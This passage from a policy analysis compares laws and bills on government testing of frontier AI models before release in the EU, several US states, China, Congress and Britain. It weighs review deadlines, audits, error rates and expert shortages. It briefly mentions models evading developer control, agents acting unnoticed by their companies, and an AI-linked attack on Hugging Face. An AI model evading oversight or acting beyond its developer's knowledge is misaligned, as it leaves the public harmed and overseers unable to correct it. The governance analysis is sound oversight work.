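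Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Lisbon in November that developers of very capable models must use outside experts to test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Article 55 of the Act does not specify who must do the testing, and the preamble mentions outside testing only "as appropriate". Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A developer that has not signed must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

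Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they put the model on the market. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the developer can launch the same day.

If a developer's documents do not establish compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can also demand safeguards and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as breaking the Act's other rules for these models. For a company with €30 billion in annual sales, 3% would be €900 million, far more than California's $1 million. But a recall comes after customers already have the model, and it cannot retrieve downloaded weights.

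These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is less likely because it was a Saturday. One set of requests covered security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after launch.

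On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their models had caused and which had happened in Europe. Both companies had filed incident reports, as the law requires. But Virkkunen said that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, even when the law requires them to report.

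The Commission is also still building its capacity to test. In September it was working on its own secure test environments, according to etailment. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on what makes an outside evaluator qualified and independent. In November the AI Office was still seeking experts' advice on embedded evaluations through the Commission's *Call for participants*.

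Germany failed to get test access to Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, but this was not a fair test of the Act because the Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun and Anthropic had not put the model on general sale. A better test will come when the Commission first asks to examine a model that its developer would rather not share. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups are already urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

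### Documents and audits in three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they launch a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law makes it harder to exaggerate a model's testing, but it does not require outside testing, so a developer could truthfully report that no outside evaluators took part.

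SB 53 also requires these developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The summaries cover a stage that a test just before launch would miss, but officials don't see the models themselves. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours.

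Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits every year from 2028. An auditor might discover that a company had ignored its own safety rules, which no test of a single model could reveal. But the audits are not tied to launches. If an auditor finished in March and the developer launched a new model in June, the developer could meet the audit requirement without any outsider having seen that model. Illinois will also need enough competent auditors by 2028. California's 2026 auditing laws may help, since the state is setting up a process for validating auditors.

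### China's review before launch

China's 2023 measures apply to generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. A service effectively needs the regulator's acceptance before it can open to the public, so the filing works much like a licence.

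Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, providers were to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, put at least 1,000 of them to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those. The risks listed in the standard included forbidden political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy and commercial rights. Press accounts from the same year describe officials putting their own questions to models, many on politically sensitive subjects.

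A pass mark of 90% may be workable for offensive remarks, but it is far too low for instructions on growing a pathogen, since a model could answer 100 questions in 1,000 dangerously and still pass. The assessment also examines what a chatbot tells the public, so an agent that can break into networks might do well on it. China has therefore shown that a government can make companies wait for its approval, but its experience is poor evidence on whether such approval catches the dangers that worry AISI or the NSA. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a model that a developer used only in-house.

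### The American AI Security Act, step by step

The bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would create the test before release that existing American law lacks. Gottheimer had called a purely voluntary framework "the Wild West" in June, in the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*. According to MeriTalk, the process would work like this:

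1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
2. Before first releasing a covered model, or deploying one it has substantially modified, a developer gives the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
3. The NSA has 30 days to examine whether the model could enable serious cyber attacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
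4. The government can extend the review by another 30 days, once.
5. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government does not finish the review in time, the developer may deploy it anyway.

The second step removes the developer's choice, and the fifth gives the findings legal force. The third step also goes beyond President Trump's executive order, whose benchmark measures only hacking.

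For Alder, the invented model from earlier examples, a review that opened on 1 March 2027 would end on 31 March, or on 30 April with the extension. After an extended review, the public launch planned for 12 May could still go ahead if the developer carried out the recommendations in the remaining 12 days. When testers found on 18 March that Alder could write an attack on water pumps, the NSA could recommend that the developer train Alder to refuse such requests, and the developer would normally have to comply.

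The retrained Alder might then count as "substantially modified", which would start another review. If every serious fix added another 30 days, a developer would have a reason to choose the smallest change that satisfied the NSA. But if fixes did not count as substantial modifications, the public could receive a version that no official had tested. The regulations could provide for a short second test limited to what had changed.

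If giving Alder to trusted partners counts as a release, an extended review would also delay their access, and rural water utilities would lose a month of their head start on fixing the pumps.

The rule on missed deadlines protects developers from an agency that delays a decision indefinitely. The American drug law of 1938 worked the same way, with the same 60-day maximum. When Congress lengthened that period in 1962, it also made companies wait for approval.

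The number of deadlines the government missed would depend largely on what counted as a substantial modification. If five developers each submitted three models a year, the NSA would have 15 reviews of 30 days each, with slightly more than one in progress on average. If each developer also substantially modified a model every month, the NSA would have about 75 reviews a year, with six in progress on average, or 12 if it extended them all. An overstretched agency would have to rush its reviews or let models through untested. A developer could make this worse by submitting a model with poor documentation, unless the regulations started the review period only once the documentation was complete.

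MeriTalk's account mentions no penalty for developers that skip the review. A small fine might not deter them, because delaying a popular model by a month could cost a large developer far more than $1 million.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon in its present form. It went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence less than two months before the end of the current Congress, when unfinished bills lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gottheimer's party will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump could still veto a reintroduced bill, and those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

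### Rival bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would rely on audits instead of government tests. Under the text from Trahan's office, licensed independent verification organisations would assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks, governance and monitoring are adequate. Developers would also have to publish information about their models and report incidents.

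The FRONTIER Act would also displace state laws. Trahan's office said that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to displace only weaker state laws and to require audits where AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

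Other proposals mainly concern who can stop a dangerous model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Senate negotiators have discussed a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That draft too would override state laws.

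Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would give the government a much narrower power. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from cyber attacks, biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically and report any such danger within 72 hours. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt one on its own.

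The draft would give developers a hearing and public reasons, which Anthropic did not get before the export controls of June 2026. A judge could presumably act quickly in an emergency, but officials would first need proof of an imminent catastrophe. Test results rarely provide that proof, and a developer's lawyers would exploit any doubt about whether a model that succeeded in a simulation would also succeed on a real network. The draft would also let developers pay their evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the findings, so evaluators who wanted repeat business would still have a reason to please developers.

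### What the Commons committee asked for

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants broader controls than any of these American bills. Its report of 18 November identifies ten gaps, including the lack of powers to access models, safety evidence before release and powers to halt deployment. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already noted in September that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor prevent the release of those that pose unacceptable risks.

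The Commons committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent verification, delay or ban deployment, pause high-risk training and testing, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

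The power to pause training and testing is the biggest difference from Gottheimer's bill. A review before release would not have covered the prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator with this power could have stopped OpenAI's tests if it had known about the warning signs. The committee therefore also wants developers to report incidents and near misses, and better protection for whistleblowers.

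Separating AISI from the regulator would also stop the people who design a test from deciding alone what a failure means. The committee says companies and the public should know who sets the limits, what evidence they are based on and how to challenge them.

Ministers normally have two months to reply to a select committee, and no formal reply had appeared by early December. The closest to a reply is Prime Minister Andy Burnham's evidence to senior MPs on 30 November, when he announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. But he presented independent checks on developers as something to agree internationally through the G20, and did not commit to the select committee's bill. The select committee had asked ministers not to delay safeguards at home while seeking such an agreement.

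A separate private member's bill would ban artificial superintelligence outright, which would avoid the difficulty of judging test results. Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, introduced it in September, and the campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq. Private members' bills seldom become law without government support.

### Which faults compulsion would cure

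A legal duty to submit models for testing would help most with companies that refuse to do so. Under the EU's rules, refusal can already cost a company hundreds of millions of euros. A legal duty would also let testers publish embarrassing results without fear of losing access to the company's next model.

Britain would gain less from such a duty than the United States would, because American developers facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably obey their own. They might delay a model's British launch to stay within the law. A power to block sales would give Britain some leverage, but using it would cut off British customers.

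Legal requirements can also stop developers from ignoring bad results, but only if they attach consequences to those results. Gottheimer's bill and the Commons committee's plan both do this, but under SB 53 a developer can publish an alarming risk assessment and still launch the model. Having to publish it might shame the company into waiting, but voluntary testers can already exert roughly the same pressure.

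Weak tests would still be weak if they were compulsory, and their mistakes would do more harm. Suppose a regulator reviewed 200 models, 20 of which were dangerous. If its tests caught 70% of the dangerous models and wrongly failed 10% of the safe ones, it would block 14 dangerous models and 18 safe ones. The other six dangerous models would go on sale with the government's approval. These error rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show how a fairly good test can block more safe models than dangerous ones when danger is rare. A regulator could wrongly block fewer models by treating a failure as the start of a longer investigation, but a fixed deadline might not leave time for one.

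A law could lengthen the testing window, but Gottheimer's bill would do so only modestly. Thirty or even 60 days would be enough for automated tests and several rounds of expert attacks, but not for building a new cyber range. A careful study of laboratory beginners, including recruitment, might also take longer. Developers could give testers more time by sharing early versions during training, as some already do voluntarily. The committee's plan to cover systems during development might make this routine.

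Compulsory testing would worsen the shortage of expertise, at least at first, because every covered model would need a review, including those that AISI now skips as minor updates. Regulators, auditors in Illinois and the verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act would all compete for the same few hundred specialists, and developers can pay them more. Even the Code of Practice, which commits developers to outside testing, makes an exception for those that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

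Congress could charge AI developers fees to pay for reviewers, as American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that let the Food and Drug Administration hire more of them. The regulator would depend partly on the industry's money, although companies could not choose their reviewers the way they now choose their auditors. The money would help over a few years, but reviewers take time to train, so a government that wanted compulsory testing to work from the first day would need to start hiring well before the law took effect.
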